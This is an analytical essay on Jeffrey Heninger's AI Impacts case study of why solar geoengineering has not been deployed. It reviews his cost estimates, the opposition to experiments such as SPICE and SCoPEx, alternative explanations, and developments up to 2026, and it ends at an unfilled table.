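# Jeffrey Heninger's case study of why solar geoengineering has not been deployed

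## Solar geoengineering and the AI Impacts project on resisted technologies

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting a little sunlight back to space to cool the Earth. Scientists have discussed the idea since the 1960s. It looks cheap compared with the damage from climate change, but no country has deployed it. In March 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, then a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, published a case study of why. He argued that climate scientists and environmental groups block outdoor experiments (releases of material into the real atmosphere for research), and that governments will not act without the results. AI Impacts was collecting examples of valuable technologies that people could have pursued but did not, because it wanted to know whether the same could happen with AI.

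### How stratospheric aerosol injection would work

Heninger's case study deals with stratospheric aerosol injection, the most discussed form of solar geoengineering, which would spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. *Solar Geoengineering*, a review of the field by Parson and Keith (2024), puts the share of sunlight they would reflect at about 1%. In the version that researchers study most, aircraft would carry sulphur dioxide to an altitude of 15 to 25 km. There the gas would oxidise over about a month and combine with water, forming tiny droplets of sulphuric acid that scatter sunlight.

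Pollution from burning sulphur-bearing fuels already cools the planet by accident, by scattering sunlight, but it also does immense harm to human health. A particle released at the ground stays in the air for a few days, while one released at around 20 km stays for more than a year and a half. Since a particle scatters about as much light at either height, releasing the material at 20 km gives the same cooling with a hundredth of the amount.

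Solar geoengineering is cheap largely because of that ratio. A country that wanted to deploy it above 20 km would still need a new aircraft, because planes that can fly that high today carry only a few tons. Parson and Keith are confident that existing engine and airframe technology is good enough to build one. They are less sure about replacing sulphur with solid particles such as calcite or alumina. These might do less damage to the ozone layer, but nobody knows whether an aircraft could spread them without the powder clumping.

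The best evidence that solar geoengineering would cool the planet comes from volcanoes. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, cites the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which put large amounts of aerosols into the stratosphere and temporarily lowered global temperatures. The Council of the EU's *Geoengineering* puts the sulphur dioxide from one volcanic eruption at 15 to 20 million tonnes, and adds that carbon dioxide levels did not fall. But an eruption is a single burst, while a deployment would go on for decades, so Pinatubo is good evidence about global temperature and weaker evidence about how a permanent haze would affect rainfall in a particular region. More generally, according to Talati, scientists understand the effect on global temperature reasonably well but remain uncertain about regional weather, ecosystems and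 farming.

Reflecting sunlight also does nothing about the greenhouse gases that cause the warming. Carbon dioxide would keep dissolving in the sea and forming carbonic acid, so the oceans would continue to acidify. Because the gases would remain, stopping suddenly would be dangerous. If a country stopped replacing the particles after years of large-scale use, the warming they had masked would return quickly, an effect researchers call termination shock.

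Heninger counts this kind of lock-in among the risks of solar geoengineering in his case study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). He also lists ozone loss from some aerosols, possible shifts in rainfall, a slight change in the colour of the sky, effects on plants and solar power, and unknown unknowns. He judges all of these much smaller than the risks of letting climate change continue. That judgement matters because a technology is only tempting if its gains exceed its dangers, and the regional uncertainty that Talati describes is a reason to treat it as tentative.

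### Why a group that studies AI took an interest

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts*. The group's stated aim is to improve understanding of the likely impacts of human-level artificial intelligence. Heninger came to the group from physics. *Jeffrey Heninger*, a staff profile from his present employer, MATS, lists plasma physics, turbulence and chaos theory, and a period of work towards fusion power. AI Impacts was hiring him as a research analyst in December 2022, and he wrote all three finished case studies for its project on resisted technologies.

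The reasoning behind the project is clearest in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay that Grace published on 22 December 2022. Many people around her feared that AI might cause human extinction but hardly considered trying to slow it down. Grace (2022) attributed part of this reluctance to a common belief that technology follows an inevitable path, so that trying to avoid any part of it would be futile and extreme.

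She replied that the world declines technologies all the time. People don't build machines that have no use, and a maker who understood the danger would have no more reason to build an AI that would probably destroy them. AI that is profitable for its developers, while its danger is distant or disputed, is a harder case. For that case, she listed technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value, but whose research or uptake seemed drastically slower than it could be because of concerns about safety or ethics.

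Her list of resisted technologies began with medical research. She wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The list also included nuclear energy, fracking, genetic modification and human cloning. She added that even a technology without opponents can go undeveloped for years. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She guessed that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought".

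Geoengineering is the eighth item on Grace's list. The entry is a single word, with no figures and no account of who held back or why. A sceptic could accept the whole list and still reject the conclusion, arguing that technologies go unused because they cost too much, work badly or can't make money, and that an AI company with a working product and paying customers has none of those problems. Answering this objection required working out what had stopped each technology on the list.

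### What counts as a resisted temptation

AI Impacts took on that work using a narrower definition than Grace's. *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines a resisted technological temptation as a case where an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect that actor.

The strength of a temptation depends on value capture, the share of the total benefit that the actor paying for a technology can keep. A technology can be worth trillions of dollars to the world but very little to whoever pays for it, and that actor needs no self-restraint to turn it down. Heninger estimates that solar geoengineering would bring a single large country a net gain of around $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of his figure for the world. His colleague Rick Korzekwa, who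 summarised the case studies in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), thought this was the biggest reason to doubt that they show strong resistance to temptation at all. He could not say whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion.

The definition also presupposes an actor who could have gone ahead. Humanity as a whole does not decide to put sulphur in the stratosphere, so Heninger separately considers global organisations, large countries, coastal cities threatened by floods, and private oil companies that want to protect their market. He concludes that large countries are the most likely to act, because they have the money and fewer coordination problems than an international body.

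The project also looks for restraint that comes from ethical concerns, from danger to people with no recourse, or from risks that the decision-maker does not believe in. A company that shelves a product because it might bankrupt the company does not qualify, because the same prudence would not restrain a developer who expects to profit while other people bear the risk. AI Impacts keeps a separate list of cases in which actors passed up a large gain for other reasons, including the AI winters (periods when funding and interest in AI collapsed) and the delay in nuclear weapons research early in the Second World War.

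Geoengineering fits this last condition awkwardly. A country that sprayed the stratosphere would be exposed to the effects along with everyone else, and Heninger's own explanation is that large countries hold back because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small. That sounds a lot like ordinary caution. Concern for others is easier to find at the research stage, among the scientists and campaigners who oppose the research. If the case belongs in the collection, it is because their objections, rather than a government's own concern for others, keep the government from learning how large the risks are.

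Researchers were to search for possible cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then pick a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it, including how much value the actor gave up and what caused the resistance. In October 2023, AI Impacts still marked the guide containing those questions as forthcoming. A collection of promising examples can show that restraint happens, but not how often. Estimating the frequency would require a comparable search for technologies that overcame similar opposition.

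### The three investigated cases

Heninger completed studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. The table follows the project's index, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Key actors | Value forgone | Period | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Global organisations, large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 (first proposal) or 2006 (end of a scientific taboo) to present | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups inhibits the experiments that must come before deployment |
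| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 (cancelled plant at Bodega Bay, California), 1987 (Italian referendum) or 2011 (German phase-out) to present | Political decisions matter; local opposition grows into a national movement; accidents act as warning shots |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Pharmaceutical companies, ethics review boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | 1974 (US law creating the review boards) to present | Review boards answer for harm but get little credit for benefit, which slows medical research |

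The figures in the value column are not directly comparable. The geoengineering figure is an annual benefit to the entire world several decades from now, while the vaccine figure covers one pandemic. The nuclear range is lower than some of Heninger's other numbers. In his nuclear study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), he estimates that the United States alone gives up tens of billions of dollars a year, including $16 billion in direct electricity costs that it would save if nuclear plants replaced coal for a fifth of its supply. These order-of-magnitude estimates show that a lot was at stake, but they are not much use for ranking the cases.

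Countries made different choices about nuclear power, which gives it an advantage over geoengineering as evidence. France gets 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy shut all of its plants by 1990, after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster. Germany decided on its phase-out after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's plants cost $1.6 billion a year in extra operating expenses and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit, in avoided waste and accident risk, was $0.2 billion. France's reliance on reactors makes it hard to argue that the technology did not work, so the explanation for the closures has to lie in politics and regulation.

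The vaccine case is mainly about institutions. Korzekwa reports that challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first such trial for a COVID-19 vaccine took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. A board will take the blame if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but it will probably not be criticized for delaying a vaccine. The companies' incentive is less clear. Korzekwa doubts that Pfizer or Moderna could have captured much of the value of an earlier vaccine, since demand was not changing that quickly.

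No country has deployed stratospheric aerosol injection, so Heninger had no equivalent of France to compare with the countries that abstained. He has to base his explanation on the history of the research and its opponents.

AI Impacts also lists plausible cases it has not investigated, including chlorofluorocarbons, nanotechnology, airships, human genetic engineering, recreational drug development, genetically modified crops, fracking, and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

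### The case study and its longer version

The geoengineering study is a short page on the AI Impacts wiki, dated 30 March 2023, the same day as the nuclear study. It covers the background, the actors and their incentives, and the efforts against geoengineering, then ends with a comparison to AI research and a few takeaways. Heninger refers readers to a longer accompanying report for details and justification.

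That report is probably *Why has Geoengineering been Rejected?*, which AI Impacts lists among its research reports under Heninger's name, dated 16 December 2022. If so, he finished the long version six days before Grace's essay came out. On the day of the essay, Stewart and Grace (2022) still described the case studies as in progress in an update on the group's work, with Heninger and Aysja Johnson working on them. A search found no full text of the longer report, so the wiki page is the main record of his argument, and some of its estimates lack full calculations.

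## Heninger's explanation: opposition to research prevents deployment

Heninger estimates that stratospheric aerosol injection would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and that by mid-century it would prevent most of the cost of climate change, saving the world about $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year. Several governments could afford the injection, but none has tried it, which Heninger attributes to opposition to research.

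### Costs, benefits and who would pay

On these figures, the benefit is between 100 and 10,000 times the direct cost. Heninger also allows for indirect costs of about $100 billion a year or less, spread around the world, from reduced solar power and possibly reduced crop growth. At $100 billion, these would far exceed the direct cost, and the benefit would be 9 to 99 times the total cost. The net benefit would still be between $890 billion and about $9.9 trillion a year.

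Other estimates are less favourable. *Climate experts' views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change* (Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger, 2019) cites direct costs in the tens of billions of dollars a year, and research suggesting that farming would gain nothing overall because the damage from scattered sunlight would cancel the benefit of cooling. The higher cost makes little difference for the world as a whole, but it could determine whether a country acting alone would go ahead.

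Heninger considers four kinds of actor that might deploy solar geoengineering. One is a broad group of countries, which most advocates would prefer. These countries could share the cost and would be less likely to come into conflict over how much to cool the planet, but they would have to agree on something very controversial. The relevant international law consists of treaties written for other purposes, some of which seem to discourage geoengineering while others seem to encourage it.

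Without other action on climate change, some coastal cities stand to lose more from flooding than geoengineering would cost. However, a city can build levees and dikes for a similar price or less.

Oil companies have a different motive, since other efforts to prevent climate change might eliminate their market. The largest make $10 billion to $25 billion a year in profit. Heninger uses their past spending to guess what they would pay to protect that profit. Some have put tens of millions of dollars a year into climate denial, which would not be enough to fund geoengineering, and some have put a few billion a year into green investments, which might be. A company that started spraying the stratosphere could also face a backlash and lose access to important markets. He concludes that the net gain is marginal, so he isn't surprised that no oil company has tried.

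That leaves large countries, some of which spend tens of billions of dollars a year on climate policy and expect net gains of tens of billions more. Heninger's figure of around $10 billion a year is the net gain from geoengineering for such a country, whether it supplements or replaces those policies. (The summary of the AI Impacts case study gives "at least tens of billions", perhaps because it leaves out the costs.) A country that paid for the whole programme would therefore keep at most about 1% of the world's net gain.

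With a margin that thin, a higher cost could turn a country's gain into a loss. A country that paid $10 billion and had a net gain of $10 billion would be receiving $20 billion in benefits. If the programme cost $30 billion instead, the same country would lose $10 billion a year, while the world would still gain at least $870 billion.

On the other hand, Heninger's figure of $10 billion may be much too low. If the benefits were proportional to income, a country with a tenth of the world economy would gain $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Heninger seems to have based his figure on what governments expect to gain from their present climate policies, but they could gain far more by stopping warming altogether. Depending on which figure is right, a large country has given up either a modest and uncertain profit or one of the best investments available to it.

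### The taboo on publishing

Heninger argues that opposition to research keeps large countries from deploying solar geoengineering, even if they stand to gain from it. He describes opposition at three levels: published papers, outdoor experiments and implementation. Work that stops at one level never reaches the next, so opponents can prevent deployment by stopping a small experiment years earlier, without having to defeat a government that wants to deploy. Korzekwa points out that this opposition can sustain itself, because one reason people give for opposing experiments is that nobody has shown the technology to be safe, and their opposition prevents the experiments that could show this.

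The opposition began with a taboo on writing about the subject. According to Heninger, scientists published only one or two papers on geoengineering a year before 2006. That year, Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, suggested cooling the planet with aerosols in the stratosphere. According to *Crafting a public for geoengineering*, he presented this as far from ideal but increasingly necessary because policymakers had failed to act on climate change. By 2009, on Heninger's count, scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

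Heninger calls Crutzen an editor of the journal "Climate Change", and Korzekwa calls him the editor of a major climate journal. The journal's name is *Climatic Change*, and *The Future Is the Termination Shock* (Malm 2023) describes Crutzen's text as an editorial, which may be why he was taken for the journal's editor. The error does little harm to Heninger's argument that a high-status scientist broke the taboo, because Crutzen had that status anyway.

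Publications on reflecting sunlight probably increased more slowly than Heninger suggests. *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering* (Oldham, Szerszynski and colleagues, 2014) found 16 between 1990 and 2007, about one a year, which fits his description of the taboo. But it found only 15 in 2008, and 49 in 2013, a year for which its data were probably incomplete. Heninger's figure of 50 by 2009 may include papers on geoengineering in general, which the study counted separately.

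It is also unclear how much of the rise was due to Crutzen. Publications on all forms of climate engineering jumped from 21 in 2007 to 72 in 2008, but most of the increase came from work on removing carbon dioxide, which he had not proposed. Campaigners and UN bodies were also paying more attention to the field at the time. *Climatic Change* had published papers in 1996 from a symposium on whether humanity could or should engineer the climate, so the earlier silence was not complete. Belter and Seidel (2013) did a separate count and found the same general trend, with more than half of all climate engineering articles from 1988 to 2011 appearing since 2008.

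### Two cancelled experiments

Heninger says that researchers have tried to run two outdoor experiments since 2010, and that neither took place. He almost certainly means SPICE in Britain and SCoPEx at Harvard.

In September 2011, researchers from several British universities working on SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) announced that they would fly a tethered helium balloon at 1 km and pump a few dozen litres of water up a hose. The water would emerge as a mist and evaporate before it reached the ground. According to *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, the scientists, their universities and outside observers broadly agreed that this was not particularly risky. The team wanted data from the test for computer models of how a full-scale balloon would behave in high winds at 20 km.

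ETC Group, known for campaigning against nanotechnology, led the opposition, and Friends of the Earth signed its letter. The campaigners argued that the balloon test would undermine Britain's role in climate negotiations. The SPICE team put the test on hold. ETC Group claimed its letter was responsible, but Matthew Watson, who led the project, said the decision came from an independent consultation, as Geoengineering Monitor's *SPICE put on ice* reports. A review panel had already given the test only a "pass pending" in June 2011, before the campaign, according to *The EPSRC’s Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective*.

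The project partners jointly cancelled the test in May 2012. Watson's personal statement, which Morton (2012) reposted in *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row*, first cited the lack of international agreements on governance. According to The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate change project*, his other reasons were public engagement and a patent application for the delivery technology, filed before the SPICE proposal. Campaigners may have contributed to the delay, but the researchers made the final decision, and a patent problem is not the kind of obstacle Heninger describes.

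The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) is a better example for Heninger. According to *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024), it would have been the world's first outdoor experiment in stratospheric aerosol injection. David Keith and Frank Keutsch planned to send a balloon fitted with propellers to about 20 km and release between 100 g and 2 kg of material, starting with calcium carbonate, a common mineral dust. The balloon would then move back through the plume, roughly 1 km long and 100 m across, while its instruments measured changes in the particles, the air chemistry and the scattering of light. If the team later tried sulphates, the Keutsch Group expected to release less than an airliner emits in a minute of flight.

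The team first needed to test the balloon. After an American launch company pulled out, the team arranged a flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden for June 2021, carrying no particles or equipment to release them. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Sámi people, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that the team cancel the flight. In the council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, they objected to the technology itself, which they said carried risks of catastrophic consequences.

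Harvard had set up an independent advisory committee for SCoPEx in 2019. In March 2021 the committee recommended suspending the flight until after proper public engagement in Sweden, including with Indigenous people. The Keutsch Group accepted the recommendation. Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to manage the flight, then jointly decided not to go ahead with it that year, according to the Saami Council's *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard to shut down*.

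SCoPEx never flew. According to *An Update on SCoPEx*, which Shaw and Stock wrote on behalf of the university, the researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work, and Keutsch announced in March 2024 that he was no longer pursuing the experiment. In an email quoted by Scientific American, he told reporters that it was time to focus on other research. ETC Group (2024), which had opposed SCoPEx since 2015, called the cancellation a victory for civil society and Indigenous peoples' organisations. In *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, Harvey (2024) also attributed the lack of field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents.

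This is close to what Heninger described a year earlier, when the project had stalled but not yet ended. Harvard's internal research funds paid for the hardware and operations, so money was not the obstacle. The main qualification is that the committee never rejected the experiment outright. In its closing statement, which Lockley (2024) circulated in *Final Report from the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, the committee asked for robust engagement with local communities before any future flight. The team could have tried to meet that condition, in Sweden or elsewhere, but chose to stop.

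### What climate scientists think

Campaigners can stop a particular flight, but Heninger believes that scientists have a wider influence, because most climate scientists oppose geoengineering and their views affect which research gets funded. He probably took the claim that most oppose it from Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger's survey, whose results he had discussed in *Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger, 2022) four months before the case study appeared.

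The survey covered 723 people from 153 countries, according to Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019). About 510 were negotiators at the UN climate talks, and the other 213 were scientists involved with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. The table shows the share of each group who gave one of the two most favourable of four answers, excluding those with no opinion.

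| Question | IPCC scientists | Negotiators |
|---|---|---|
| Is it important to include geoengineering in climate negotiations? | 31% | 50% |
| Should more investment go to research and development? | 31% | 64% |
| Would you favour large-scale deployment in a climate emergency? | 52% | 68% |

The second row supports Korzekwa's wording, that a minority of climate scientists support research, but it is weaker evidence that the majority oppose it. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger asked about *more* investment and counted only "high degree" and "moderate degree" as support. They would therefore have grouped scientists who were content with existing research, or wanted only slightly more, with those who wanted none.

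The third row fits poorly with Heninger's explanation, because a slim majority of the scientists with an opinion would favour deployment in an emergency. But 37 of the 213 gave no usable answer to that question, and counting them as non-supporters lowers support to 43%.

Dannenberg writes in *The future of geoengineering* that experts who were more pessimistic about the world as a whole were less supportive of geoengineering, while those who expected heavy damage in their own country were more open to it. Scientific opposition may therefore be weakest in the countries with the most to gain.

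Other surveys show a clearer difference between experts' views on using the technology and their views on studying it. *Do climate engineering experts display moral hazard behaviour* (Merk, Poenitzsch and Rehdanz, 2018) found that experts did not consider stratospheric aerosol injection a viable policy option and thought its risks were larger than laypeople did. In a later survey of climate experts in India and the United States, *Expert perceptions of the viability and importance of solar geoengineering*, only 3% supported deployment and 35% opposed it, but most said that more research was needed. In 2025 more than 40 experts warned that geoengineering would probably fail and could be dangerous, although *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that scientists' views are shifting as climate predictions become more dire. This evidence supports Heninger's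 claim if he means that few climate scientists want to deploy the technology now, but it is much less certain that most of them oppose research.

### From scientific opinion to funding

Heninger's explanation also depends on scientists' views influencing what governments fund. He notes that IPCC reports do not recommend geoengineering experiments, and says that funding agencies seem to rely on those reports and on local climate scientists.

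Some official advice was encouraging, though. In 2021 the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, recommended a research programme costing $100 million to $200 million over five years, or $20 million to $40 million a year. Known worldwide spending on solar geoengineering in 2020 was under $6 million, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who funds and who pays* (2026).

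A favourable report did not quickly bring in money on that scale. The Heinrich Böll Foundation traced $128 million of spending worldwide by governments and philanthropists between 2020 and 2025, though it thinks the real total was at least three to four times higher. Sceptical scientists may have had more influence than the Academies, as Heninger's account would suggest, or politicians may have had their own reasons to avoid the field. Public agencies had funded some research, however. Oldham and colleagues found that the US National Science Foundation, Britain's Natural Environment Research Council and the European Commission were among the funders acknowledged most often in papers on climate engineering.

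### From missing experiments to missing deployment

Finally, Heninger argues that large countries seem unwilling to use a technological fix for climate change until outdoor experiments have measured its effectiveness and risks. He reaches this conclusion partly by elimination, after deciding that neither moral hazard (the worry that the prospect of geoengineering will weaken efforts to cut emissions) nor the lack of global governance fully explains why no country has deployed geoengineering. He gives no example of a government that wanted to deploy it but held back for lack of data.

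The two cancelled experiments would not have provided much of that data. SPICE would have tested a balloon and a hose. SCoPEx would have improved how climate models represent particles and ozone chemistry, but a plume from 2 kg of dust can't show how a permanent haze would affect the monsoon. The Keutsch Group said its experiment was not a test of solar geoengineering. It also warned that the limitations of current simulations may make them "look too good", so better experiments could have made governments more cautious.

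A government that wanted direct evidence about regional climate would have needed a long series of larger experiments. SCoPEx's opponents stopped one such series before its first flight with little effort, which supports Heninger's claim that preventing research can prevent deployment. But even if both balloons had flown on schedule, probably no country would be spraying the stratosphere today.

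## Other explanations, and what has happened since 2023

Rick Korzekwa was not surprised that no country had deployed solar geoengineering. In his AI Impacts summary of the case studies, now titled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, he accepts Heninger's account of the research but suggests reasons for not deploying the technology that don't involve scientists or campaigners. Other writers blame the lack of international rules, and some think that not deploying it is the right decision.

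### Weak incentives and no hurry

A country that cooled the planet would cool it for everyone, and it could not make other countries pay for it. Korzekwa's main doubt about the case is how much of the benefit such a country could keep for itself.

If a large country would gain $10 billion a year after costs, it should deploy even if that is a small share of the total benefit. Low value capture explains restraint only if the country's own net gain is close to zero, as it could be under the higher cost estimates, or if every government is waiting for another to pay.

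Governments also have little reason to hurry, because the particles would work within months to years and, as Korzekwa notes, the costs of global warming are not yet very high. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that climate change has so far done only marginal damage to human societies, and that people who want to save geoengineering for an emergency are assuming there will be a clear threshold. Without one, a government could keep waiting for decades.

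But waiting to deploy is a poor reason to skip the research. A government that might want to cool the planet in 2050 should find out beforehand whether it can, especially as it would need a new aircraft. Korzekwa himself says the lack of urgency doesn't explain the lack of research. Weak incentives also can't fully explain why experiments are rare, since SCoPEx had funding and still never flew.

### Moral hazard and missing governance

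Moral hazard is the first of the two explanations that Heninger found insufficient. In *Geoengineering: the Gamble*, Wagner complains that people usually misuse the term, which strictly means that someone protected from a risk has less incentive to guard against it. Solar geoengineering would offer only partial protection, since the oceans would continue to acidify.

The worry does have some basis. In July 2026 George David Banks, a former energy adviser to President Trump, urged Republicans to support research into the technology as an "insurance policy" that would temporarily allow continued use of fossil fuels (Solar Geoengineering Updates, 2026). Heninger accepts that higher emissions would require more geoengineering and increase its risks.

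Heninger's answer to the moral hazard explanation is that countries' present efforts to prevent climate change are not what a rational actor would do, so nobody can predict how geoengineering would change them. But governments could still be holding back for fear that it would weaken those efforts. A stronger reply is that moral hazard should only deter governments that want to cut emissions. A government that would rather keep burning coal would see it as an advantage, and no such government has deployed geoengineering either.

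The second argument is that solar geoengineering needs global governance to prevent conflict, and none exists. Heninger replies that large countries often pursue their own interests when international law is uncertain. No international law prohibits outdoor research or deployment, according to SRM360's *Outdoor SRM Experiments*.

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded three two-day simulations of such negotiations, in which 35 academics, policy experts, campaigners and practitioners played governments and other actors. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that the players did not agree on a framework for governing stratospheric aerosol injection in any of the three. Strategic competition and sovereignty drove the talks more than concern about the climate. Players representing states also exploited the unclear line between research and deployment to protect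 experiments at home.

These were role-players rather than officials, but they behaved much as Heninger would expect. His reply leaves out how other countries would react. Campaigners for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement point out that nobody knows who would be liable for lost crops or fisheries, and that it would be hard to prove what caused a particular drought. A country that sprayed the stratosphere could be blamed for every failed monsoon, whether or not it was responsible. Compensation claims or sanctions would reduce a gain that is already small. If fear of these consequences is what deters governments, they might fund research at home but would not deploy the technology even after successful experiments.

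### Public suspicion

Korzekwa says he does not fully understand how small advocacy groups stopped experiments. He suspects that public distrust of attempts to manipulate the environment is part of the reason. SRM360 cites governance experts with a related idea, that the "symbolic act of going outside" crosses a line because it makes deployment seem more real, even when the environmental effect is tiny.

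Heninger says little about public opinion, and the available evidence mostly supports that choice. In Merk and colleagues' survey, laypeople were less worried about the risks than experts were. Geoengineering News (2026) listed British public support for research among the month's main stories in *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)*. People who support research may not support deployment, but their support is still relevant because Heninger says opponents block research.

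Researchers, universities and advisory panels made the decisions in the SPICE and SCoPEx cases. If public hostility were the main obstacle, politicians who answer to voters would be doing most of the blocking. American politicians have since become much more active, but too late to explain what Heninger observed.

### The argument that abstaining is right

A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* gives some support to Heninger's view that unchecked climate change is the greater danger. According to Breakthrough Energy's *Geoengineering quantified*, the study found that heat from unchecked climate change would kill more people than any extra pollution from solar geoengineering. But this comparison leaves out the dangers that worry critics most.

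Aaron Tang and Luke Kemp concentrate on those dangers in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2021). They consider a small, well-coordinated programme low-risk and worry mainly about a large one that masks a great deal of warming. A nuclear war or another global disaster could interrupt it, and termination shock would then hit societies that were already struggling to recover. The risk depends on how much warming the particles are masking and how long the interruption lasts, so we can learn little about it from an average year of successful cooling.

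People's estimates of that risk depend partly on how stable they think the world is. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, anyone who expects industrial civilisation to last will consider a failure to maintain the programme unlikely, while researchers who expect industrial society to limit itself will consider it a serious danger. Heninger does not work through a scenario like Tang and Kemp's in his short case study.

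Official bodies are also cautious. A Royal Society report, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Royal Society report geoengineering is a really bad idea* (2025), found robust evidence that deployment could lower global temperature, but this finding was about "globally-coordinated" deployment. In May 2026 the UN Environment Programme released a working paper whose title, as Solar Geoengineering Updates lists it, states that the evidence does not support the technology as a viable climate solution.

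Dakota Gruener runs Reflective, a non-profit organisation that aims to speed up solar geoengineering research. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, writes that after six decades nobody knows whether the world could use stratospheric aerosol injection responsibly or should rule it out. She proposes 45 research activities to find out. On her view, Heninger's confidence about the risks is premature, but his complaint about the missing research is justified.

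It matters which of these reasons is the real one, because self-interested caution does not count as resisting a temptation. A government that holds back because it fears drought at home or retaliation from its neighbours is protecting itself, and one that expects no profit is not tempted. The blocking of research is the remaining candidate, but it is an imperfect match, because the campaigners who opposed the Swedish balloon flight were restraining others rather than giving up a gain of their own.

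### Releases in the stratosphere

Heninger counted only two attempted experiments, both cancelled, but at least one small release had already taken place when he wrote. The SATAN (Stratospheric Aerosol Transport and Nucleation) project launched high-altitude balloons in 2021 and 2022, and SRM360 reports that one released about 400 g of sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere. The team considers it a research experiment, though other researchers have questioned whether it had any scientific or engineering merit.

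That quantity is within the range the SCoPEx team planned to release. SATAN's flight therefore suggests that the opposition Heninger describes depends on who runs an experiment and how many people know about it. Talati likewise observes that experiments in public view have met strong pushback and sometimes been cancelled, while similar efforts have advanced in less visible settings.

According to the German broadcaster DW, the small American company Make Sunsets began launching balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Mexico and the United States in 2022, before Heninger's case study appeared. (SRM360 dates the launches from 2023.) The company did not wait for anyone's approval, and Mexico responded by banning solar geoengineering above its territory. Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" to individuals and companies and says it has released 213 balloons. SRM360 calls the credits unverified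 and does not regard the launches as science, so the launches have done nothing to fill the gap in evidence that Heninger thinks holds governments back.

They do show how easily a private company can put sulphur into the air, and how hard it is to make money from it. In December 2026 the company had 13 months of cash left, according to the headline of *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026). Its voluntary customers pay for a benefit that they share with eight billion other people, which is a clear example of the value-capture problem.

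Stardust, a US-Israeli company that entered the field in 2023, has a more promising business model. It is developing particles of silica and calcium carbonate, which it says would be safer than sulphates. It hopes to patent them and win government contracts to make, spread and monitor them (SRM360, *Stardust*). The company raised $15 million at first and another $60 million in 2025. Its chief executive says it won't deploy the technology until governments authorise it (Meyer 2025, *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months*).

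Heninger's list of possible actors does not include such a company. He asks who would gain from a cooler climate, but a contractor would be paid from the programme's budget. Stardust's investors are betting that a supplier can profit even if its customer gains little. This weakens the value-capture objection for companies but not for governments, since Stardust still needs a government willing to pay. The prospect of profit also gives a private company a reason to lobby for deployment.

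Sources disagree about Stardust's testing plans. Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere* says the company intended to release particles from aircraft at around 18 km, starting in 2026, and *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*, a review of that year's news, gives April 2026 as the date for airborne experiments. SRM360 describes a different plan, in which a modified jet would suck in stratospheric air and test the particles on board without releasing them. It adds that later reporting found no current plans for outdoor tests. Stardust has confirmed only low-altitude equipment checks using commercially available materials, such as the white smoke used at air shows.

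As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a Stardust test in the stratosphere. SATAN's 400 g release remains the only confirmed stratospheric release that its organisers describe as research.

### Alameda and the British programme

Some of the best-known recent experiments concern marine cloud brightening, a different form of solar geoengineering that would spray sea salt into low clouds to make them reflect more sunlight. In April 2024 scientists from the University of Washington began spraying salt particles from the deck of the USS Hornet, a former aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. Some residents and activists objected, and the city council stopped the experiment that June.

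Alameda is good evidence for Heninger's claim that small groups can block individual projects. It fits his account of scientific opinion less well, because scientists had started the work and elected councillors ended it. It also has little direct bearing on stratospheric aerosol injection, because the test was meant to answer questions about clouds.

ARIA's £56.8 million programme is a larger test of Heninger's explanation. In spring 2025, ARIA announced funding for 22 projects. Most of the work is modelling, laboratory research, monitoring or governance, but five projects include outdoor experiments. The table is based on ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*.

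| Subject | Method | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
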